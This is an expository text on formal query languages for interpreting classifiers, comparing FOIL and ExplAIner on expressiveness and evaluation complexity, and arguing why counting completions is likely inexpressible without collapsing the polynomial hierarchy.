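Barceló and colleagues hoped for a definition of interpretability that doesn't depend on a few chosen queries. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) took a step in that direction by introducing *FOIL*, a language in which users can write their own queries. Its formulas combine "and", "or", "not", "for some" and "for every" with two basic statements: that a full input gets label 1, and that one partial instance can be turned into another by filling in open features. With these, users can define a sufficient reason or ask whether a bank's model would accept any married applicant without children.

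In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove that FOIL is both too weak and too hard to evaluate. It can't define a smallest sufficient reason, even for decision trees. Their proof uses a tree that outputs 1 if the first n features are all 1 or the remaining p features are all 1. When every feature is 1, these two groups are the only minimal sufficient reasons, and which is smaller depends on n and p. But no single FOIL formula can distinguish p = n from p = n + 1 once both groups are large enough. FOIL is also hard to evaluate because, for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query is hard for that level on decision trees.

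The new language, ExplAIner, adds a comparison of how many features two partial instances fix, and it limits how formulas can alternate "for some" and "for every". Any fixed ExplAIner query then needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver. This holds for every class of models where it can be checked in polynomial time whether all completions of a partial instance get label 1, and whether all get label 0. Decision trees, d-DNNF circuits and linear classifiers meet this condition, but neural networks don't unless P = NP. For linear classifiers, the check only requires computing the highest and lowest possible sums.

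#### Can ExplAIner express a count?

ExplAIner compares numbers of fixed features, not numbers of completions, and none of the ten queries that Arenas and colleagues write in it counts completions. It can express that every completion preserves the prediction, or that at least one changes it. It can also express "at least three completions get label 1" with a formula that requires three different completions with that label, but such a formula gets longer as the number grows.

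A single formula that tests whether the count reaches a number we supply almost certainly doesn't exist. If it did, a fixed number of calls to an NP oracle would answer each test for a linear classifier, and binary search would find the exact count after a small number of tests. An NP oracle would then be enough to solve a #P-complete problem, so by Toda's theorem the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This argument doesn't rule out such a formula for decision trees alone, where counting is already easy.

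Barceló and colleagues proposed adding counting operators in their earlier paper on query languages. Their example is the question of whether a bank's model accepts more of the possible applicants with children or without. This question is easy for a linear classifier, since a feature with a positive weight can never lower the number of accepted inputs. But an operator that returns any count would make some queries #P-hard on linear classifiers, so a few calls to a SAT solver would no longer be guaranteed to answer them.

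*Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) discusses another kind of language, first-order logic with summation, which treats a neural network as a weighted graph. Its sums range over the graph's nodes, so a fixed formula adds up only polynomially many terms, whereas a completion count may have to cover 2^k inputs.
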